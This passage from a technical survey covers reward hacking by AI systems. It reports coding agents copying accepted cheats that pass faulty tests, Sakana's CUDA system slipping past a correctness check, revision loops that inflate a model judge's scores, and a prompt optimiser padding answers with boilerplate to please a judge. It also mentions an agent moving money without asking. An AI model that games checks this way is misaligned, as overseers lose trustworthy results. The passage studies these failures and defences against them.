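Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The acceptance sentence explains most of this difference: 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they received it, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when they didn't.

Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because in these live teams chance did not decide who saw a cheat. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat will tempt its teammates as well, so the cheats and the easily tempted agents end up together. The 4% is also far below the 33% of the first round, as we would expect if the teams with clean records were mostly those with less tempting problems. (Honest examples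 are unlikely to have held the agents back. In a later experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%.)

Planted records avoid this difficulty. Vaid gave three models the same problems, varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, and ran 78 agents for each combination.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
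| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat that agents see accounts for most of the increase in cheating. Across ten comparisons with 1,779 agents, seeing one accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, with a 95% confidence interval from 72 to 197. That would raise a 7% cheating rate to about 90%. Pooling the experiments another way gave a factor of 63, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it is very large under both methods.

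### Whose cheat it was

A working cheat with no author and no label had a much weaker effect. It raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and in that first experiment, attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. In later experiments, the cheat's source made a bigger difference. Agents copied cheats that other agents had really written in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, compared with 72 when the record presented the identical cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt.

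"Copied" here means that the agents adopted the approach. In the first experiment, every agent who cheated wrote its own code.

### What the label does

Vaid also kept the cheat the same and varied its recorded status. Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat marked as accepted than one left unlabelled, marked as rejected, or marked as accepted and later reversed. A one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected.

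The effects of the labels and the acceptance sentence partly overlap. With both, 81 of 84 agents cheated. The number fell to 74 without the labels and to 68 without the sentence. In a separate experiment with neither, 54 of 84 still cheated.

The mixture model of the previous sections does not easily explain this. In that model, a kept answer changes the weights only through its text, so identical code should have the same influence whatever its label. The label experiments suggest that agents also treat acceptance as permission. Agents often cited acceptance in their written reasoning, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". As Vaid acknowledges, such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour, so the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence.

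Weaker evidence comes from a probe that Vaid trained on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. Its scale runs from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed). An accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably.

Permission can't be the whole explanation, because agents also copied rejected cheats. An agent can learn from a recorded cheat how to pass a test that every honest attempt fails, without concluding anything about who wrote it. Neither explanation requires the agent to infer which reference policy the record came from, so the study shows that accepted exploits lead to more exploits but doesn't test the posterior calculation.

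A note that the visible test was known to be wrong reduced cheating more in some models than in others. It roughly halved the rate for gpt-4.1 (86% to 44%) and gpt-5.6-terra (61% to 32%), but gpt-5.6-luna still cheated 81% of the time, down from 95%. Telling gpt-4.1 that the record merely described what teammates had done had little effect (86% to 80%).

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. It is unclear how much of this cheating came from seeing the earlier cheat, because the experiment had no group that saw an empty record. In other experiments, the same model cheated between 0% and 44% of the time with an empty record, depending on the set-up.

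### Carrying the habit to a new problem

After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, agents received a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

The agent's weights never changed. Most of the habit came from the conversation, which still contained the accepted cheat and usually the agent's own cheat, and starting a new conversation removed most of the effect. A system that passes on whole transcripts instead of notes would presumably keep the effect.

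### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether one cheat could spread through a large group. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code.

On the first of two problems, the honest agents stayed silent, and cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, but there were too few networks to tell whether the difference is real.

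On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so all the evidence of spread through large networks comes from the first programming problem. The agent counts imply that eight networks worked on the first problem and four on the second. The evidence shows that a cheat can spread without any acceptance label, but a single problem gives little idea of how often that happens.

Honest agents could slow the spread by posting a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. In teams with an unlabelled record and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a similar experiment, a warning cut cheating from 54 of 84 cases to 18. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect.

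Warnings worked much less well when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. Placing a note in the record above an honest agent's code, instead of in the team chat, hardly helped (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note).

### Which models copy

All five OpenAI models and both open models cheated more when they were shown an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even though it recognized the problem. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

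Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite order, so the results above should not be read as a ranking of developers. They trained two small open models to cheat on programming tasks by interfering with the test software, then showed 14 other models three to ten of the cheating models' passing submissions from other tasks. A stricter evaluator, on which the trick did not work, confirmed which of the 14 models' submissions were cheats.

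When shown code from the more influential of the two cheaters, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69% to 77% and Claude Opus 5 in 15% to 17%. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%, but it cheated in 15% to 25% of cases where it failed its first attempt and got the test output back, so testing only one attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Most of the open models rarely copied the cheat, perhaps because they couldn't carry it out.

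### When copied cheats grow or die out

Unlike in Vaid's task, an honest program can pass here, so honest work competes with cheats for places among the examples. Hu and colleagues worked out which side wins. In their chains, each agent reads $k$ passing submissions by the agent before it. Let $x$ be the share of cheats among those submissions. When $x$ is small, an agent sees exactly one cheat with probability of about $kx$, and it then produces a cheat of its own with probability $\theta_1$. If it passes honestly with probability $u_0$ when it sees no cheats, the share of cheats among the next set of passing submissions is about

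$$x_{\text{next}}\approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x$$

Rare cheats spread if the factor $k\theta_1/u_0$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent gets five examples ($k = 5$) and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat ($\theta_1 = 0.1$). On tasks that agents solve honestly 80% of the time ($u_0 = 0.8$), the factor is 0.63 and cheats disappear. On tasks they solve honestly 25% of the time, the factor is 2 and the share of cheats doubles at every step, even though the agents are no more inclined to cheat.

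The experimental results are consistent with this. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheats. On hard tasks, those a given model solved at most half the time, cheats persisted in several chains long after the agent that introduced them had left. In one kind of chain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, they became more common. Code comments that presented the cheat as legitimate also became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next, though no one had asked for persuasive comments. The estimated factor for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks was above 1 when the code contained such comments.

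Vaid's task is close to a worst case. Correct code can't pass, so $u_0$ is practically zero and no accepted honest solutions dilute the cheats. Hu and colleagues saw the same contrast when an agent combined four submissions into one program, which was almost never a cheat if an honest submission had also passed.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, ran into the problem outside a controlled experiment. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) describes its system for finding faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Language models first translated an operation from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into a working kernel, then improved it in rounds. In each round, the system prompted the models with up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered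 from slowest to fastest, and sampled four new ones. An archive also supplied successful kernels from related tasks as examples.

This is close to the filtered loop, with the correctness check as the filter and speed as the score. Lange and colleagues reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, and a few had speed-ups of more than 50 times. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company also claimed its programs ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster.

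Outside users soon found that some results were wrong. One measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to an error in the code. Within days, Sakana admitted, in a statement Halfacree quotes, that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The system had also found ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, tightened the evaluation and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results pointed to gains of 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

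The February paper now reports the flaw in a small percentage of cases. Even a small percentage matters in a search for the fastest program, because a program that skips the work will often be faster than one that does it. A few such programs can account for the most impressive results while barely changing the median.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the revised paper, appeared in September. It reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times for an updated system on 200 of the original tasks. The average fell to 1.49 when the team excluded the nearly 90 tasks that were themselves faulty. In most of these, the PyTorch program used for comparison did unnecessary work, so a correct kernel could look far better than it was. One of the February paper's headline examples, multiplication by a diagonal matrix, is such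 a task. In other faulty tasks, the output barely depended on the input. The fall in the average therefore shows the effect of faults in the tasks, separately from the flaw in the evaluation code.

The new version tests programs under more varied conditions and has language models screen them first, but it still puts the fastest accepted programs back into the prompt.

Neither paper reports how many programs took an exploit from an earlier one. The incident therefore shows that a search with reuse found a flaw, but not that reuse spread it, because several programs could have found the same flaw independently.

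Later work on the same kind of task comes closer to showing that agents carry shortcuts over from earlier attempts. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) examined agents that made up to 40 attempts at each of 59 problems, and distinguished new shortcuts from inherited ones. Once an agent had found a shortcut, it did not go back to legitimate methods, and stronger models had more inherited shortcuts. In one set-up with GPT-5.2, the average speed-up was 2.85 times with the shortcuts excluded and 5.34 times with them included. However, the study had no comparison group of agents that could not see their earlier attempts, so agents may have repeated a shortcut because the problem made it easy to find again.

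Such exploits are common enough to matter even if no later program inherits them. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for these programs, the evaluators rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions as exploits. The most common kind, 6.4% of all submissions, calculated with less numerical precision than the task required and converted the result back before the check.

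## Revising essays and prompts to please a model judge

A judge model can steer a writer just by telling it what to change, even if it never shows the writer examples of cheats it has accepted. In the usual loop, one language model writes a draft, and a judge gives it a score and written comments. The judge may be another language model or the same one with a different prompt. The writer revises the draft with the comments in its prompt, the judge scores the new version, and the cycle repeats with all weights fixed. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof search works roughly like this, and its proofs improved.

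Reward-filtered sampling passes on much less information than a judge's written comments. A filter can keep an exploit answer only after one turns up by chance, but a comment can lead the model to write one. If a judge mistakes long introductions for depth, a filter favours them only when some drafts already have them, whereas the comment "expand the introduction" will probably produce one in the next draft. Comments speed up useful corrections too. Pointing out that the third reference doesn't exist can fix in one step an error that might otherwise take many samples to remove.

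### Essays that the judge overrated

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on 23 human-written personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 revised each essay five times using comments from a second instance of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 did the same with comments from GPT-4. The writer and the judge both had a rubric that covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. The judge scored each criterion from 1 to 10 and also gave an overall score.

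The team also hired 23 human graders, native English speakers with humanities backgrounds, who used the same rubric. Three graded each version. No grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions, so nobody could reward an essay just for looking like an improvement on the last one.

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were revised, GPT-3.5's scores rose and then levelled off far above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or declined in the later ones. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but its scores and the human scores did not move in opposite directions, because the human scores for its later versions rose.

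Pan and colleagues suspect that a writer and judge based on the same model share weaknesses, so the edits lead to essays that both misjudge. But when they had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each version without access to the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited GPT-3.5's weaknesses, the fresh copy should have overrated them too. The inflated scores therefore seem to come from the conversation and not from the text of the essay alone.

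The writer and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds of the conversation. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly exceeded the human ones, and by more with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, even though the judge still saw earlier drafts. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected. It remains unclear why seeing the same number of rounds should matter so much.

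### In-context reward hacking

Pan and colleagues use the term *in-context reward hacking* for this failure, in which the judge's scores keep rising while quality, as people see it, stagnates or falls. The term is broader than inference-time reward hacking as defined earlier, which requires the true reward to fall.

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), a separate team with a different Pan as first author, used the same term in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. They studied harms that the objective doesn't account for. When a language model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement, the tweets became more engaging but also more toxic. The readers were simulated, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model writes when revising for engagement than of how real audiences would respond.

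Their paper distinguishes two processes. In *output refinement*, the model improves something it has produced, such as a tweet. In *policy refinement*, it changes its course of action in response to feedback. For example, an agent that cannot pay a bill because the balance is too low might move money from another account without asking.

### Seven newer models

The models in both papers are now several generations old. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) ran a similar loop with seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each wrote a complete project, with a short paper on the findings and the code to download and analyse the dataset. A grader model read the files and a report on whether the code ran, then scored and commented on 26 criteria. The writer revised twice. Every model graded every writer,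 including itself, in three separate runs, for a total of 147.

The average score rose from 59% to 76%. The six models other than the writer gave the final projects 73%, so the graders in the loop did not score very differently from the rest.

But the outside graders were also language models using the same rubric, and they can share blind spots. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well. Only one, simulated data in place of real data, lowered the scores substantially. Another blind spot involved a criterion that required a statement of which AI tools the author had used. All 21 final projects by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named Anthropic and none named DeepSeek, yet they received full marks for this criterion, up from 81% in the first round. No person reviewed the models' projects, so it is hard to tell how much of the 17-point rise was real improvement.

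Some of the rise had little to do with the comments. In one control, the writers revised twice without feedback. In another, they had the whole budget of time and tool calls in a single session. The table gives the average final scores from the models other than the writer.

| Writer | One long session | Two revisions, no feedback | Two revisions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 93% | 94% |
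| GPT-6 Sol | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 78% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 8% | 45% |
| All seven writers | 63% | 65% | 73% |

The two strongest writers gained almost nothing from feedback. Haiku 4.5 gained a great deal, because 15 of its 21 first drafts scored zero for using generated data, and it rarely corrected this until a grader pointed it out.

On average, models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other models did. The difference ranged from 37 points higher for Haiku 4.5 to 7 points lower for Opus 5.5, and models that scored their own projects generously tended to score all projects generously. Using one model in both roles, as in the essay experiment, therefore doesn't always produce a lenient judge.

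### Tables with a known answer

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, checked a revision loop against reference answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned images of tables into HTML, judged its own output against the image and revised it seven times. A program measured how closely each version matched the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and 42% of the tables got worse while 24% got better. On 272 tables from other kinds of documents, the average barely changed.

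In one financial table, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell, as in the reference. The judge's feedback wrongly described this as an error that obscured the table's hierarchy. Following that feedback, the next version introduced a mistake by turning the label into a merged header across the full width.

Yet the loss didn't depend on such comments. When Kim reran the loop on 99 of the tables with only a generic instruction to improve the output, the average loss was the same. Another test without comments added an instruction to keep the table's structure unless the image clearly contradicted it. This cut severe losses from 3.6% of the financial tables to 0.8%. Much of the damage seems to come from requiring another revision of a draft that is already right.

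These results concern damage from revision more than reward hacking, since the judge's scores were often tied and gave little guidance. Part of the loss also comes from a disagreement about layout conventions. Kim repeated a related experiment that had shown an average loss, and the loss did not recur.

### Defending a correct program

Programming gives a cleaner measure of how wrong feedback affects correct work. In the study of wrong tests described earlier, Chen and colleagues took 184 problems and swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each, leaving the other tests correct. The feedback is always a failed test, and a correct program fails only the altered tests. A model that has written a correct program therefore sees only wrong feedback and has to avoid changing its program in every round.

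All six models in the main comparison lost accuracy. GPT-5 solved 82.4% of the problems at its first attempt, 71.4% after one revision and 78.1% after eight. It often changed a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then failed a correct test and changed it back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 60.5% after one revision and 51.2% after eight, because its errors more often accumulated. With the original, correct tests, Claude's accuracy kept improving.

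Blatant shortcuts were fairly rare in most of the models. In one, a program had to recognise prime numbers, and an incorrect test listed 0 as prime. The model added a special case for 0, with a code comment that this followed the feedback. More often, the models reinterpreted the whole problem so that the incorrect test made sense, apparently concluding that they had misread it. Such reinterpretations accounted for 40% to 70% of the failures in most models. These models seem to have relied too heavily on the feedback, whereas the agents in Vaid's swarm study were mostly copying a cheat that had worked.

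Training can strengthen that trust. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 8B to revise programs in response to test results. Eight revisions raised its accuracy from 46.6% to 56.9% when the tests were correct, but lowered it from 47.0% to 41.4% when two tests were wrong. The trained model changed 855 programs to fit a wrong test, compared with 229 for the original model. Adding wrong tests to the training data reduced that number to 85, and accuracy then rose slightly over eight revisions despite the wrong tests. However, it also made the model more reluctant to follow feedback on a separate benchmark with correct tests, where it did slightly worse.

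### An exploit saved in a prompt

A bad comment in these loops spoils one essay, table or program, but a flaw it introduces into a prompt can affect later outputs too, because a developer reuses the prompt for new inputs.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automatic prompt improvement on contract review and code assessment. In one case, a language model optimiser rewrote the instructions of an agent that looked for defects in contracts. A judge model checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt to make the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of these terms. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying defects.

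The numbers are rough because they come from single runs, and the contract tests with human explanations had at most 19 cases each. No single set of 19 or fewer cases can produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different cases. The mechanism is easier to believe than the exact size of the jump, since boilerplate adds no information about a contract.

Reusing a prompt spreads such an exploit much further than selecting among answers does. Best-of-n has to sample the exploit again for each question, but an instruction in a shared prompt applies to every answer, so adding one can make a rare exploit nearly universal in one step. The optimiser also chooses prompts by their average score over many cases, which favours a trick that works on all of them over a real fix for one.

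Testing the prompt on new cases wouldn't expose the boilerplate if the same judge graded them, because the preferred terms would raise scores there too. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes this point about shared judges generally, and adds that prompts have an advantage over trained weights because people can read them, compare versions and undo changes. Deleting the boilerplate from the prompt would correct all later explanations.

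The agent's real performance stayed flat in the keyword case but got worse in another of Wahi's cases. A software bug had reversed a label, so the judge counted a correct warning about missing tax clauses as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt, which removed them for every later contract.

Training a model against a judge can also produce a gap between the judge's scores and actual quality, but the changes are in the model's weights, where nobody can read them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model was trained on a judge's verdicts. The share of its school mathematics answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of its wrong answers before training and 89% after one round.

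### When feedback improves the work

Iterative feedback often does help, most clearly when it gives the writer new information. Correct test results do this, and so did graders' comments that Haiku 4.5's data broke the rules. Feedback also tends to help more when the judge is more capable. In Alexander's experiment, Haiku 4.5's final projects averaged 45% after comments from Opus 5.5 and 36% after its own comments. GPT-6 Sol averaged 95% with comments from Opus 5.5 but 91% with comments from Haiku 4.5, about the same as with no comments. Each of these averages comes from only three runs. Some graders also gave the writer little to act on. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, gave a perfect score to 51% of the projects it graded.

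The first revision usually brings most of the benefit. In the same experiment, it added 13 points and the second added 5. When the grader rescored an unchanged project, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the score changes in the last round were smaller than the grader's variation. Revisions also broke 26 projects that had run before, nearly always because the writer ran out of time or tool calls. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) found that quality levelled off after about three rounds.

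Feedback can also reduce how much an answer covers. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) had models list the weaknesses of scientific papers. After one round of a judge's comments, Llama 3 8B made more accurate points but covered 12.6 percentage points less of the reference list of weaknesses, because it polished its earlier points instead of looking for new ones. A stronger model improved on nearly every measure after one round, but further rounds helped less and could make the lists worse.

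A writer can reject some revisions. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) kept a new version only if a judge preferred it to the old one, and stopped when none was better. The first revision beat the original in 94% of comparisons, and the fourth beat it in all of them. Without the judge's check, answers grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. But the rule protects good drafts only if the judge can recognise them. On Kim's financial tables, choosing the version with the highest judge score gave worse results on average than keeping the first version.

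Room for improvement may explain part of the difference. Kim compared six table-writing models and found that the loop tended to help those whose first versions fell furthest short of their best later ones. One model that started weak gained about 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale, while one that started strong lost about 0.06. But measuring room for improvement requires reference answers, and developers mostly use model judges for tasks where they have none.

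## Choosing how hard to select

Developers mostly use reward models and model judges for tasks where they cannot check every answer. But they can often check a few hundred, and they can use those answers to estimate how strongly to select before the true reward starts to fall. This kind of defence limits the reward model's influence without changing the model itself.

### HedgeTune, step by step

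Khalaf and colleagues call this approach hedging, and their algorithm for it is HedgeTune. For best-of-n it has four steps:

1. Collect answers that have both a proxy reward and a true reward. The true reward can come from people, from a checking program or from a model that is too expensive to run on every request.
2. Convert each proxy reward to its percentile $u$ among the collected answers.
3. Use these pairs to estimate how quickly the average true reward changes as $n$ grows.
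4. Search for the $n$ at which this slope is zero, and round it to a whole number.

After that, selection needs no more true rewards. The slope is zero when

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. The factor $1+n\ln u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it. At $n=4$ the dividing line is the 78th percentile, so a slightly larger $n$ takes probability from answers below that line and gives it to answers above it. At the peak, the gains and losses in true reward cancel.

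In the constructed example, where the top 5% of answers are worthless, the average true reward is $\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{n(n+1)}=-\ln 0.95\approx 0.051$$

The left side is the proportional gain from reaching a higher percentile, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The right side is the constant proportional loss from drawing more exploit answers. The solution is $n\approx 3.94$, which rounds to 4, the hacking threshold found earlier.

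A slope of zero can also mark a low point. The turning-point theorem fails as stated, so it doesn't rule out more than one solution. In the earlier counterexample, the equation has solutions near $n=3$ and $n=45$, and the average true reward at 45 is only 0.05. Low points are a practical concern too, because in some of Khalaf and colleagues' own runs the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large $n$. A developer can avoid choosing a low point by using the same data to estimate the average true reward at every $n$ under consideration and picking the $n$ with the highest estimate.

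Detecting rare faults requires a lot of calibration data. If one answer in 10,000 is an exploit answer, the hacking threshold is 100, but a calibration set of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no exploit at all. Judging true quality only for the highest-scoring answers avoids most of the judging, because best-of-100 returns an answer from the top 5% of scores more than 99% of the time.

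### Tuning soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n keeps the pool size fixed and adjusts $\lambda$. Let $U_1,\dots,U_n$ be the percentiles of the answers in a pool and $V$ the percentile of the chosen one. The average true reward stops rising when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r_t(V),\,V\mid U_1,\dots,U_n)\big]=0$$

The covariance is calculated within each pool, then averaged over many simulated pools. If the average is positive, giving high-scoring answers more probability would still help in a typical pool.

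The main text gives a simpler condition, which uses the covariance over all chosen answers together. This condition is wrong for small pools because it includes differences between pools, which $\lambda$ cannot affect. The appendix derives the correct condition, but it is harder to use than the one for best-of-n because the turning-point theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues ran into numerical instability when they tried standard estimates.

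In the constructed example with a pool of 64, the best $\lambda$ is about 4.6 when the scores are percentiles. This gives an average true reward of 0.59, compared with 0.04 for best-of-64. However, taking the highest-scoring of just four answers gives 0.62 and requires generating only a sixteenth as many answers.

When only the top 5% of scores were wrong, Khalaf and colleagues measured a 10% gain in the probability that the chosen answer's true reward exceeded a random answer's by at least 10%. This gain needs the same comparison, because it was measured against best-of-n at the same pool size, where best-of-n was already past its threshold. In the tests with trained proxies, tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat as the pool grew. Its main advantage is therefore that an oversized pool does much less damage.

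### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also introduced *Best-of-Poisson*, a method with a single setting, $\mu$, that can vary continuously. It draws one answer plus a random number of extra ones, and returns the answer with the highest proxy reward. The number of extra answers follows a Poisson distribution with average $\mu$.

The first answer falls below percentile $u$ with probability $u$. All the extra answers fall below it with probability $e^{-\mu(1-u)}$. Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

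$$q_\mu(u)=(1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

Best-of-Poisson's distribution is very close to the exponentially tilted distribution, which gives the highest average proxy reward for any given KL divergence from the reference policy. Khalaf and colleagues calculated that when the two distributions have the same average proxy reward, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.007 nats larger. Because the averages match, this difference is also the KL divergence between the two distributions.

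Plain best-of-n does almost as well by this measure. The same calculation gives a difference of at most about 0.023 nats, at $n=3$. The main practical benefit of Best-of-Poisson is that $\mu$ can be set between whole numbers, but the compute used then varies from request to request.

Being close to the tilted distribution also doesn't indicate a high true reward, because the tilted distribution is optimal for the proxy, which is wrong at the highest scores. In the constructed example, the best possible average true reward is 0.62 for best-of-n, 0.60 for Best-of-Poisson and 0.59 for the tilted distribution.

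### Weighing several models

HedgeTune adjusts a single number. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second one, which controls how much to trust the reference policy's own probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ *tempers* the reference policy. Values above 1 favour answers that already have high probability under that policy, which can offset a high score on an unusual answer. The weight $\beta$ *tilts* the distribution toward high-scoring answers, as $\lambda$ does, but it can also be negative. The distribution then favours low-scoring answers, which is useful when the reward model is consistently wrong. HedgeTune is essentially the case where $\alpha=1$ and $\beta \ge 0$.

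The same formula can combine any number of models. Each model $i$ gives an answer a score $s_i$, either a reward or the log-probability of the answer, and each score has a weight $\omega_i$. Wang and colleagues call the result a *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*, or SLOP. An ordinary logarithmic opinion pool requires weights that are not negative and add up to one, and SLOP drops both requirements. In practice the method draws $n$ answers from the first model and chooses among them with probabilities

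$$P(\text{choose } y_j)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i s_i(y_j)-s_1(y_j)\Big)$$

It subtracts $s_1$ because the answers already come from the first model, so its probabilities have had their say once.

To find the weights, Wang and colleagues take calibration questions with known answers, sample candidates for each and check which are correct. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to make the correct candidates as probable as possible, with an optional penalty on large weights.

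In their first test, a model that reads images answered multiple-choice science questions with the help of an artificial reward model, whose accuracy the team could set. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. The image-reading model alone was right 63% of the time, or 66% if it always gave its most likely answer. Relying entirely on a bad reward model lowered accuracy to the reward model's own level, whereas the calibrated mixture never did much worse than the image-reading model alone. When the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, which is about the rate of guessing, calibration produced a negative $\beta$ and accuracy rose again. But every answer was a single letter, so selection could not turn up rare answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The test shows that calibration can detect an unreliable score, which is easier than detecting a score that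 fails only among the highest-scoring answers.

The second test used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 solutions to each problem, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. The team again calibrated on 200 problems with reference answers and tested on the remaining 1,119. The table gives accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 solutions. The third column shows results for the single scoring rule that turned out best, and the last shows results for always picking the solution with the highest weighted score.

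| Model writing the solutions | One random solution | Best-of-n with the best scorer | Equal weights | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a stronger model choose among a weaker model's solutions. Calibration adds 1 to 3 percentage points for the three weaker solution-writing models and nothing for the strongest. None of the four scorers was a trained reward model, so the results are better evidence about combining models than about preventing reward hacking.

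Adding more scorers helps less if they make the same mistakes. For yes-or-no questions and bell-shaped scores, Wang and colleagues derive how accuracy depends on the correlation between equally good models. By their formula, if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of models is only as accurate as two independent ones. They also calculated the weights directly from the averages and correlations of the scores. This worked nearly as well as calibration for two of the writers but no better than a random solution for Gemma, apparently because the correlations made the calculation unstable.

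### Capping the reward

A developer can also limit the gain from very high scores by capping the proxy reward, which replaces $r$ with the smaller of $r$ and some maximum $B$. A cap can change which answer best-of-n returns, because all answers that reach it are tied, whereas a strictly increasing rescaling of the scores cannot.

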